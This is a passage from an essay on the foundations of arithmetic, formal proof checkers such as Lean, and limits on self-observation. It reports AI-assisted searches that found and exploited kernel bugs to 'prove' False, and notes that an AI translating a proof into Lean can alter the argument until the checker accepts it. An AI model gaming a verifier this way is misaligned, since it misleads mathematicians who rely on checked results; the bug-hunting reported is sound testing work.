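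Artemov now accepts that a selector can be worthless. He describes one that, if n codes a contradiction, derives the required sentence from that contradiction. To exclude such tricks, he demands an informal proof that gives a real reason for consistency, and uses the formal version only to check that the informal proof uses nothing beyond PA. He gives the same answer to the objection that an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. He adds that defenders of Con(PA) also need informal judgement, to reject formulas like Rosser's or Feferman's. That is a fair reply, but the case for consistency then rests entirely on the informal proof, which uses induction for formulas of every complexity, so anyone who doubts PA will doubt that proof as well.

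Gadsby explains that a system T can give a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition is trivial when W is T. PA does not meet it when W is PA₁, the next system on the ladder, so PA cannot give a selector proof of PA₁'s consistency.

Artemov's formal proof also falls short of the conclusion he wants. It establishes that for every n, PA proves that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that no n codes a contradiction, we must also trust that what PA proves about such codes is true. PA cannot prove that general principle, because Con(PA) would follow from it. Artemov's claim that Con(PA) is about non-standard elements is also doubtful. Under the intended interpretation, "every number" in Con(PA) means every ordinary number, as it does in any theorem of PA.

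Grobner extends the selector proof to set theory and sees it as an intermediate result, stronger than proving the instances one at a time and weaker than proving Con(PA). He says that it does not challenge Gödel's theorem. That seems right. Artemov has found a uniform way for PA to check its own derivations, but although he calls PA a "self-certified verification engine", only someone who already trusts PA can use that certification.

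### What a theorem of arithmetic is about

We can prove by logic alone that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms for addition. According to *if-thenism*, a mathematician who asserts a theorem of arithmetic means only that it follows from the axioms. According to *realism*, the theorem is true of the numbers, and deriving it from the axioms is one way to find that out.

If-thenism avoids the need to explain what numbers are. It also suits geometry well, where people can study Euclidean and hyperbolic axioms without saying that either set is true. But it fits poorly with what people believe about arithmetic. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* asks whether anyone is really agnostic about 2 + 3 = 5 and willing to assert only that the Peano axioms imply it.

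Gödel's theorems raise a more serious problem. Later work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, completed in 1970, shows that Con(PA) is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. If PA is consistent, neither this claim nor its negation follows from the axioms. An if-thenist who identifies truth in arithmetic with following from the axioms must therefore say that the claim is neither true nor false, even though anyone who found a solution could check it by multiplying and adding.

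The if-thenist also needs to say that PA is consistent, because everything follows from inconsistent axioms, which would make the theorems worthless. But "no contradiction follows from PA" is a claim about all finite derivations, and it has the same structure as a claim about all numbers. It cannot mean only that "PA is consistent" follows from some axioms, since "PA is inconsistent" also follows from some consistent axioms. So an if-thenist about numbers has to be a realist about derivations, and it is hard to see why realism about strings of symbols should be easier to defend than realism about numbers.

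A possible way out is second-order logic, in which statements can be about "every property" as well as "every number". The second-order Peano axioms have essentially only one model, so each sentence of arithmetic or its negation follows from them. But no mechanical set of rules captures everything that follows in this sense, and the notion of "every property" is at least as hard to explain as the notion of number.

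Realists have to explain how people know anything about objects that have no location and cause nothing. Scientific American describes two realist accounts of why people accept the Peano axioms: they may find the axioms self-evident, or they may treat them as conjectures with the right consequences, as physicists treat quantum mechanics. Empiricists object to the first account that nobody has a "mind's eye" for seeing that an axiom is true. The second works only if people can recognise some consequences as right independently of the axioms. Gödel thought both accounts could be correct. In both, a proof in PA depends on a starting point that nobody has proved, so realists do not get an unconditional truth in this report's sense either, even if the theorem could not have been false.

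Realism seems to me less objectionable than if-thenism for elementary arithmetic, since the if-thenist ends up relying on the same kind of facts as the realist. Realism is less compelling for set theory, where many undecided questions have no solution that anyone could check by calculation.

### Doubt, physics and minds

Gödel's theorems are no reason to doubt arithmetic. By the second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, so we should expect a reliable system to lack this proof. We still have reasons to trust PA. Its axioms seem true of the numbers, Gentzen's proof supports it from partly different assumptions, and a very large amount of mathematics has not produced a contradiction. These reasons don't give a non-circular guarantee of consistency, but a mathematician doesn't need one to be justified in using induction.

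Gödel's incompleteness theorems also do not show that a physical theory must leave some physical phenomena undescribed. Even if the first theorem applies to a physical theory, the sentence that the theory cannot decide may be about a polynomial equation that makes no difference to any particle or field. Limits on what an observer can measure from inside a physical system have to be shown by separate arguments.

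The most disputed application is to the human mind. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can be equivalent to a mind, because for any consistent machine that does arithmetic, there is a sentence the machine cannot prove but a human can see is true. Roger Penrose developed similar arguments in 1989 and 1994. The standard reply, dating to Putnam in 1960, is that people can see only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person would have to be able to tell whether any given formal system is consistent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly implausible.

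Lucas answered that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, and that he can then rely on that assurance. But someone can correctly believe that a machine is consistent without being able to prove it. Penrose added an argument in which the reasoner knows that its own mathematical beliefs are sound. David Chalmers objected that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The problem resembles Löb's theorem, which implies that a system that proves its own reliability for every sentence is inconsistent.

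In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or no human could ever settle certain questions about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. He believed the mind surpasses machines but recognised that his theorems do not prove this. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf reached a related conclusion, that a person might be a machine of a particular design and be unable to find out which design.

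## A false proof that proof checkers accepted

Mathematicians now rely on machines to check formal proofs that are too long for anyone to read, many of them written by AI. In July 2026 two widely used checkers accepted an invalid proof. The cause was bugs in both programs' code, not the rules of logic that the code applied.

### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and then checks the proofs. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

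Users rarely write out every step of a proof. In Lean they use *tactics*, programs that search for steps, and Lean assembles the result into a *proof term*, a complete formal record of the proof. A comparatively small program called the *kernel* then checks the term against the rules of Lean's logic. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, for example, a user only has to write that both sides agree by calculation, and the kernel unfolds the definition of addition until they match. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a bug in a tactic can't get a wrong theorem accepted as long as the kernel is correct, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

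An older design, due to Robin Milner, doesn't need to store proofs. The program has a protected type of object called "theorem", and only the functions that apply the rules of inference can create one. Paulson (2017) explains in *Computational Logic* that users can add their own proof-finding code to such a system without endangering its correctness. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way. Storing proof terms takes a lot of memory, but it allows a second, independently written program to check the same proof.

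### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve the number when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the Collatz conjecture false. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of "False", a sentence that has no proof if Lean's logic is consistent. Since every statement follows from "False", the same trick could also have "proved" the conjecture true. Lean's chief architect describes the incident in de Moura (2026),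 *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 announced a corrected version.

When the kernel processed certain definitions of data types, it dropped part of the definition without checking it, so an invalid expression in that part could go unnoticed. Nanoda checked that part, but an unrelated bug allowed the invalid expression in Kumar's file to pass. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it. The version that accepted the file was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

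De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. To exploit it, someone had to send a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that handles ordinary input would have caught the invalid expression. Mathematicians who had written proofs in the normal way therefore had little reason to worry about them. De Moura disagreed with some people's suggestion to ban code that bypasses the normal route, because an attacker could get round a ban and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

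People using AI found other bugs that summer. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 credits Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that mattered only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more with the company's internal models. Lean's release note of 10 August 2026 separates the bugs that affected only that unsafe setup from those that persisted when users exported a proof and rechecked it.

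In a similar search in March 2026, experts guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. The result depended on where the experts directed the model and, like a null result for alpha, covers only the places people looked, so it isn't good evidence that Lean was safer. By July it was clear that Lean's kernel had bugs too.

### What a certificate depends on

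When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the theorem is only as secure as several other things:

- The logic has to be consistent, and for many theorems it also has to be sound.
- The kernel has to apply that logic correctly.
- The compiler, software libraries and hardware that run the kernel have to work.
- The formal statement has to mean what people take it to mean.

Kumar's file exploited a bug in the kernel, but the surrounding software can fail too. Lean's release note of 21 August 2026 describes a memory fault that someone could have extended into a proof of "False" on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. According to the same note, old versions of a library for large-number arithmetic gave wrong results in rare cases. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in a function that splits text. The bug made Lean display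 the blue check marks of a finished proof beside a few lines of nonsense, although the kernel was not at fault.

According to Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory with an added axiom is consistent. The axiom says that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, can't prove they exist.

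Bresolin and Mamino prove that a sentence about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic if and only if it has one in the strengthened set theory. Anyone who accepts that set theory as true can therefore accept what Lean's logic proves about whole numbers. Consistency alone would not justify this, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

For some statements, the consistency of Lean's logic is enough to guarantee that a proved statement is true. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that every positive whole number satisfies a certain inequality. If the hypothesis were false, some number would violate the inequality, and a finite calculation could show this. Lean's logic can carry out that calculation,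 so if it also proved the hypothesis, it would be inconsistent. But no finite calculation could refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, so a consistent system might prove it even if it were false.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

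People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. He replaced the required equality with a condition based on subtraction. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, just as 3 + 3 − 6 is. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six of his kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the formal statement, but that statement isn't the Goldbach conjecture.

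A Lean expert could spot either mistake in a few lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom used AI to prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard writes in his Xena post that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is correct, which makes sense because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove. But this is evidence about what the statement means, which the kernel doesn't check.

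Sometimes the code was never meant to cover the whole result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, Buzzard says, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. For instance, the code for a paper on an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960 proves one of the paper's corollaries.

A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying prose is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is proved even if the prose is wrong. But mathematicians who read the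 prose to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

The Riemann hypothesis was a more favourable case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved it. Dozens of people compiled the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks Sutherland ran on the first day. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof checker Nanoda accepted the full proof in just under 28 minutes. The hypothesis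 is proved, and so are the other theorems of 2026 that AI-written Lean code states and proves.

### Kernels that come with a proof

One way to prevent kernel bugs is to put less in the kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, contrasts Lean with systems such as HOL Light, which derive their rules for defining data types from a few axioms. Deriving them is tedious, but a mistake in the process can't produce a contradiction. Lean has its rules for data types in the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson, who created Isabelle, admits that it has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

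Another way is to prove that the kernel is correct. Such a proof shows that the kernel never accepts "False", and so that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. People who verify a kernel must therefore either weaken the logic it implements or add a stronger assumption to the logic they use for the proof.

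John Harrison did both for HOL Light in 2006. HOL stands for *higher-order logic*, and one of its axioms, the axiom of infinity, says that an infinite collection exists. Harrison removed this axiom and used HOL to prove that the weaker system was consistent. He then added to HOL an axiom that provides a much larger infinite collection, and used this stronger system to prove that full HOL was consistent. His proofs covered a description of the kernel close to its actual code, but not the mechanism for introducing new definitions or the compiler that turns the code into something a computer can run.

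Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, closes these gaps. Its correctness proof covers definitions and extends down to the machine code. The proof still assumes a set theory large enough to interpret HOL and a mathematical description of how the processor behaves. HOL4, a related proof assistant, checked the proof, so anyone who relies on it also relies on HOL4.

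Lean is harder to verify because its logic and kernel are more complicated. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean, with a formal description of Lean's logic and a partial proof that the checker follows it. Proving that the logic is consistent will require the large sets of the strengthened set theory. In August 2026 the proof about the checker didn't yet cover the rules for data types. Carneiro had ported the code for those rules from the official kernel, so Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug too. De Moura thinks that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

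After the Collatz incident, Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a verified checker sooner. He supervised Claude as it wrote one, called con-leche, and proved it correct. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is partly circular, since people wanted con-leche because they doubted that kernel. The check is still useful evidence, because the kernel would have wrongly accepted the proof only if it had another bug and the proof relied on that bug. Other kernels can check the proof too, but running con-leche on it would add little.

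### The value of a second checker

Suppose a faulty proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of two checkers. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that it passes both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But suppose that one in ten of the faulty proofs that pass the first checker also pass the second, because the programmers of both checkers misunderstood the same rule. The chance is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A third checker by someone with the same misunderstanding would hardly help.

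Lean4Lean shared a bug with the official kernel because they shared a design. Nanoda's author wrote his own code, but one of the bogus proofs behind the August fixes passed both nanoda and the official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection, but how differently people wrote them matters more than how many there are. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's, but a mistake in the shared method would affect both versions.

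The two bugs used in the Collatz file were unrelated, but multiplying the probabilities of triggering each one would still have been misleading. That calculation applies to a faulty proof that triggers both bugs by accident, whereas this file combined them. Suppose each checker has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a bug that a determined person or AI could find. If these chances are independent, there is a 1 in 100 chance that both checkers have such a bug, and a proof that exploits both may get through. This risk is the same even if an ordinary proof might trigger either bug only once in a million times. So far the danger seems to be mostly hypothetical for AI. Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

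Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the memory that proof terms need. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same incident, since the file needed two distinct bugs to succeed and would have failed against an up-to-date nanoda. He also reports that nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes that OpenAI had helped find by then. That supports using a second checker, but it doesn't quite answer Paulson. People found those mistakes by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that someone believed.

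### Is a computer proof empirical evidence?

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the *four-colour theorem*, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked because nobody could check them all by hand.

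Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check it in full. Mathematicians had to accept an essential step of the four-colour proof on the evidence that a computer had run correctly. Tymoczko compared this to a community that accepts whatever a brilliant mathematician called Simon announces, because Simon has always been right before. He concluded that the four-colour theorem is known partly by experiment, as results in physics are.

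Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that long calculations by hand also depend on empirical beliefs, for example that the person calculating was careful. Published proofs aren't fully formal. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a striking gap between what a proof is in theory and how mathematicians use proofs in practice. If Tymoczko's argument works for computer proofs, it seems to work for any proof too long to keep in mind at once, which would make much of mathematics empirical even before computers.

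Tyler Burge rejected the conclusion itself in 1998. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory, but Burge thinks memory only makes the reasoning possible and isn't a reason to believe the theorem. He says much the same about seeing a result on a screen. In his view, people are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have grounds for doubt. This entitlement doesn't rest on experience, so someone could know a theorem *a priori* from a computer.

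The events of 2026 make Burge's condition about doubt hard to ignore. For the purpose of checking, Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A reader who knows this has grounds for doubt, and removing them takes empirical evidence about which checkers someone ran, in which versions, and which bugs were known. Burge could reply that evidence that removes a doubt needn't become part of the reason for the belief. But a well-informed reader still shouldn't believe the theorem until they have that evidence.

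James Fetzer made a different point in 1988, about programs rather than theorems. An abstract procedure can be proved correct, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical object will do. His article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, who objected that they had never promised such a guarantee. Fetzer was right about the distinction. The correctness proof for con-leche is about a procedure, and we have to observe whether a particular computer followed it on a given run.

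This doesn't make the theorems themselves empirical. In *Naming and Necessity* Kripke imagines someone who learns from a computer that a certain number is prime. That person relies on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, but someone else could learn the same fact by calculation alone, and the number is necessarily prime. Likewise, the Riemann hypothesis follows from its axioms whether or not any computer is working, but most people who believe it do so because several programs ran on physical machines and gave the same answer.

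## An observer inside the system it observes

The computers that check proofs and the people who read the results are all physical objects. An object of limited size has a limited number of states, which restricts what it can register about the world it belongs to. Unlike the limits set by Gödel's theorems, this restriction does not depend on the logic the observer uses.

### A world of three bits

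A world of three bits, a, b and c, has eight possible states, but an observer made of a and b has only four. If a is 0 and b is 1, the world is in state 010 or 011, and the observer is the same in both. A larger observer has the same problem. If it makes up 90 bits of a 100-bit world, each of its states is compatible with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states of the world.

The observer can still find out about c. Suppose an interaction copies c into b. Afterwards b and c are equal, so the world is in state 000, 011, 100 or 111, and the observer can tell these apart from its two bits. But this only works if the copying succeeded. The observer's bits are 0 and 1 in state 011, which the copying could have produced, and also in state 010, which it could not. Neither bit records whether the copying took place. A larger observer could record this in another bit, but that bit might be wrong too.

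### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general version of this limit. It holds for classical and quantum systems, and whether or not the laws of nature involve chance. The proof uses two maps:

- The *restriction* takes each state of the whole system to the state that the observer has in it. In the three-bit world, it takes both 010 and 011 to 01.
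- The *inference map* takes a set of observer states to the states of the whole that are compatible with the observer being in one of them after a measurement. It represents what the observer can conclude from a reading.

The theorem requires *proper inclusion*, meaning that at least two different states of the whole have the same restriction, so the observer's own state doesn't determine everything about the rest of the system. The inference map must also be consistent. If a reading indicates some state of the whole, the observer must have that reading in that state, because the observer is part of what it describes.

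Suppose that s and s′ are different states of the whole with the same restriction, r, and that the observer can identify each of them. Then one set of readings points to s alone, and another points to s′ alone. By consistency, r belongs to both sets. An observer in state r would have to conclude both that the whole can only be in state s and that it can only be in state s′. These conclusions contradict each other, so the observer cannot identify both states.

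This argument works even where counting states does not. In a world of infinitely many bits, an observer made of every second bit has as many possible states as the world does. But two world states can still agree on all the observer's bits and differ elsewhere, so the observer cannot tell all the world's states apart.

Proper inclusion does not hold in every possible world. If the laws of the three-bit world guaranteed that b always equals c, only four states would be possible, no two of them would look the same to the observer, and the theorem would not apply. Our universe doesn't seem to be like that. No influence travels faster than light, which takes more than a second to reach Earth from the Moon. So a state with a flash on the Moon and a state without one can be identical in everything concerning people on Earth at that moment.

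Breuer's theorem does not rule out an observer identifying some states exactly. The theorem is about present states, but if the laws are deterministic, it also limits knowledge of the past, because an observer's reading that fixed the exact state of the world an hour ago would also fix its present state.

In quantum physics, the theorem has a consequence that one would not expect from counting bits. Suppose an observer has a pointer that can be left or right, and measures a particle whose spin can be up or down. The two can enter a joint state that combines "left and up" with "right and down", with either a plus or a minus sign between the two parts. Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, notes that every joint state with the same two probabilities leaves the observer in the same reduced state, which is the standard description of one part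 of a larger quantum system. The observer's reduced state is therefore the same for either sign, so the observer cannot determine which it is. A second apparatus outside can determine it by measuring the pointer and the particle together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains. But the second apparatus faces the same limit for any system that includes itself.

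Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, adds the assumption that measuring something disturbs it, and gives a diagonal argument. If every measurement changes the value it is supposed to reveal, a measurement that correctly reported its own undisturbed result would have to give a different result from the one it gives. Svozil grants that in classical physics the disturbance can be as small as one likes, as when a very light pendulum responds to a very heavy one. In quantum physics the instrument and the object must exchange at least one quantum. However, the argument needs every possible value to change, and quantum measurements don't always change the value. For example, measuring a particle's spin twice in a row along the same direction gives the same result both times. Breuer's theorem is more secure because it doesn't depend on any claim about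 disturbance.

### Devices that answer yes or no

An observer may want only the answer to a question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, rather than the whole state of the world. Wolpert (2007) showed in *Physical limits of inference* that no observer inside the universe can guarantee a correct answer to every such question.

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The setup function, X, gives the way the device is configured in each history, including the question that someone has put to it. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. The quantity of interest is another function on U, written Γ, such as tomorrow's rainfall in whole millimetres. The device *infers* Γ if for every value g that Γ can take, there is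 a setup x that occurs in at least one history and for which:

in every history with X = x, Y = 1 if Γ = g, and Y = −1 if not

So for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to g?", the device needs a setup that guarantees the right answer.

No device can infer its own conclusion function, Y. Since Y is either 1 or −1, the device would have to correctly answer both "Is Y equal to 1?" and "Is Y equal to −1?" Its answer is the value of Y, with 1 meaning yes and −1 meaning no. Any setup answers the first question correctly, because the correct answer is Y itself. The correct answer to the second is −Y, so a setup that guaranteed it would need a history in which Y = −Y. This is impossible because neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative.

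A machine with a green lamp for "yes" and a red lamp for "no" can't correctly answer whether its red lamp is about to light up, because whichever lamp it lights gives the wrong answer. More computing power would not help, nor would telling the machine the answer in advance. Gödel used a similar kind of self-reference when he applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability.

The question can also appear to be about the outside world. Suppose the laws are deterministic, no two noon states lead to the same midnight state, and a computer gives its answer at noon. Someone lists the midnight states that follow from every noon state in which the computer answers yes, then asks it whether the universe at midnight will be in a state that is not on this list. A yes is wrong because the universe will then be in a listed state, and a no is wrong because it will then be in an unlisted one.

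Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong in a limited sense. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one moment and could calculate the whole future. The theorem applies to this intelligence only if it is part of the universe and has to give its answer there. A machine with a third lamp for "no answer" could also avoid a mistake, but it would not have answered the question.

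The theorem doesn't put any particular quantity out of reach of all devices. The question that a particular device cannot answer is designed around that device, and another device may be able to answer it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states this more carefully than Wolpert's original paper did, and proves that for every quantity with at least three possible values, there is a device that infers it. However, a "device" here is only a pair of functions, so it may not be possible to build.

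### Two devices that predict each other

Two observers cannot always each cover what the other misses. Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, which means that every setup of the first can occur together with every setup of the second. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be their answers, each either 1 or −1. If the first device infers the second, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If the second infers the first, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₂ would equal −Y₂, which is impossible.

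The condition is essential. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, and only these four histories are possible:

| Switch | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| agree | yes | yes |
| agree | no | no |
| disagree | yes | no |
| disagree | no | yes |

Each device correctly answers whether the other's answer is yes when the switch is on "agree", and whether it is no when the switch is on "disagree". So the devices infer each other, but only because nobody can set one to "agree" and the other to "disagree".

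One device *strongly infers* another if it can force the other into any setup and also answer both questions about the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable, so a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls this and the result about distinguishable devices a "monotheism theorem".

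These theorems concern guaranteed answers. A weather forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't infer the weather in Wolpert's sense, but the forecasts are still useful. Two people who know each other well can also often predict each other, as long as neither is trying to be unpredictable.

### Testing a model of oneself

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system can't represent itself completely by using one part to monitor the rest. Adding a monitoring component to a computer, for example, also adds something that needs monitoring. They conclude that a system cannot, in general, test its model of itself empirically.

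The result rests on a general model of physical interaction in which the monitoring part and the rest of the system have separate states, so they are not quantum-entangled. Each receives only a finite amount of information about the other, all of it through the boundary between them. The argument would not apply if a monitor had some other access to the rest of the system.

*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) describes the observer's position in terms of a *black box*, a system that an observer can probe from outside but cannot open. A finite observer with finite energy can record only a finite list of inputs and outputs. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that such a list never determines what is inside. Suppose a lamp has lit up each of the thousand times someone pressed a button. That record fits both a simple switch and a counter that will keep the lamp off at the next press.

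The same difficulty applies to a model of anything else. Engineers testing someone else's machine from outside can't rule out a hidden counter either. The conclusion that self-models are untestable "in general" is also weaker than it may sound. A person who believes they can hold their breath for three minutes can easily find out that they are wrong. Finite tests can't show that a self-model is complete, but they can refute it, or support it over a limited range, much as a null result supports the constancy of alpha over the range that physicists have checked.

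### A program that contains its own text

It might seem that nothing can contain a full description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. But the following instruction produces an exact copy of itself when someone carries it out:

Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

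The regress doesn't start, because the phrase appears once as an instruction and again, in quotation marks, as the text the instruction works on. Programmers write self-reproducing programs in the same way. In the late 1940s John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on this principle. The machine follows a description to build a new machine, then copies the description into it. Cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

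In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved the *recursion theorem*. If every program is numbered, and f is any computable rule that turns each program's number into the number of another program, then for some n, programs n and f(n) do exactly the same thing. Svozil uses this to obtain a program that prints its own number. For any number y, it is easy to write a program that prints y whatever its input. Let f(y) be that program's number. By the theorem, some program n does the same as program f(n), which prints n. So program n prints its own number, from which anyone can recover its full text.

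A program can print its own text, count its own instructions or simulate itself step by step, but a complete description of itself doesn't let it answer every question about itself. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* applies this limit to physics. If a deterministic system can house a general-purpose computer, no procedure can predict everything the system will eventually do. Strictly, the computer needs unlimited memory, since one with a fixed memory must either stop or repeat a state, and a larger computer could in principle find out which.

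Simulation does not avoid this problem. Svozil recalls Karl Popper's example of Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story so slowly that he falls further behind the longer he lives. Similarly, a computer that simulated the whole universe in full detail would have to simulate itself doing so, and it could not be expected to predict events before they happened.

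### The state of the world and its laws

The text of a program is different from the state of the computer running it. The text may be a few lines long, while the memory holds billions of bits that change constantly. Physics has a similar distinction between laws and states. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but no library could hold the positions of all the bodies it describes.

The *Game of Life*, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a world whose law we know completely. It is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if exactly two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns of cells work as general-purpose computers, so it is reasonable to imagine an observer made of cells. Breuer's theorem implies that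 such an observer could not distinguish all the states of the grid. Wolpert's theorem implies that there would be questions it could not be sure of answering correctly. Yet it could know the rule, write it down and use it to make correct predictions about the cells nearby.

So these theorems don't rule out a correct final theory of physics. They limit complete knowledge of states and guaranteed answers to every question, whereas a final theory would state the laws. A theory can be true of a system that includes the observer even if the observer cannot measure that system's exact state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article therefore overstates Breuer's theorem when it presents it as a limit on the universal validity of physical theories.

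### Hawking's argument from Gödel

In 1980, Stephen Hawking thought that physicists might find a final theory by the end of the century. In a 2002 lecture, "Gödel and the End of Physics", he said he had changed his mind and now doubted that there could be one. He gave two reasons that involved Gödel.

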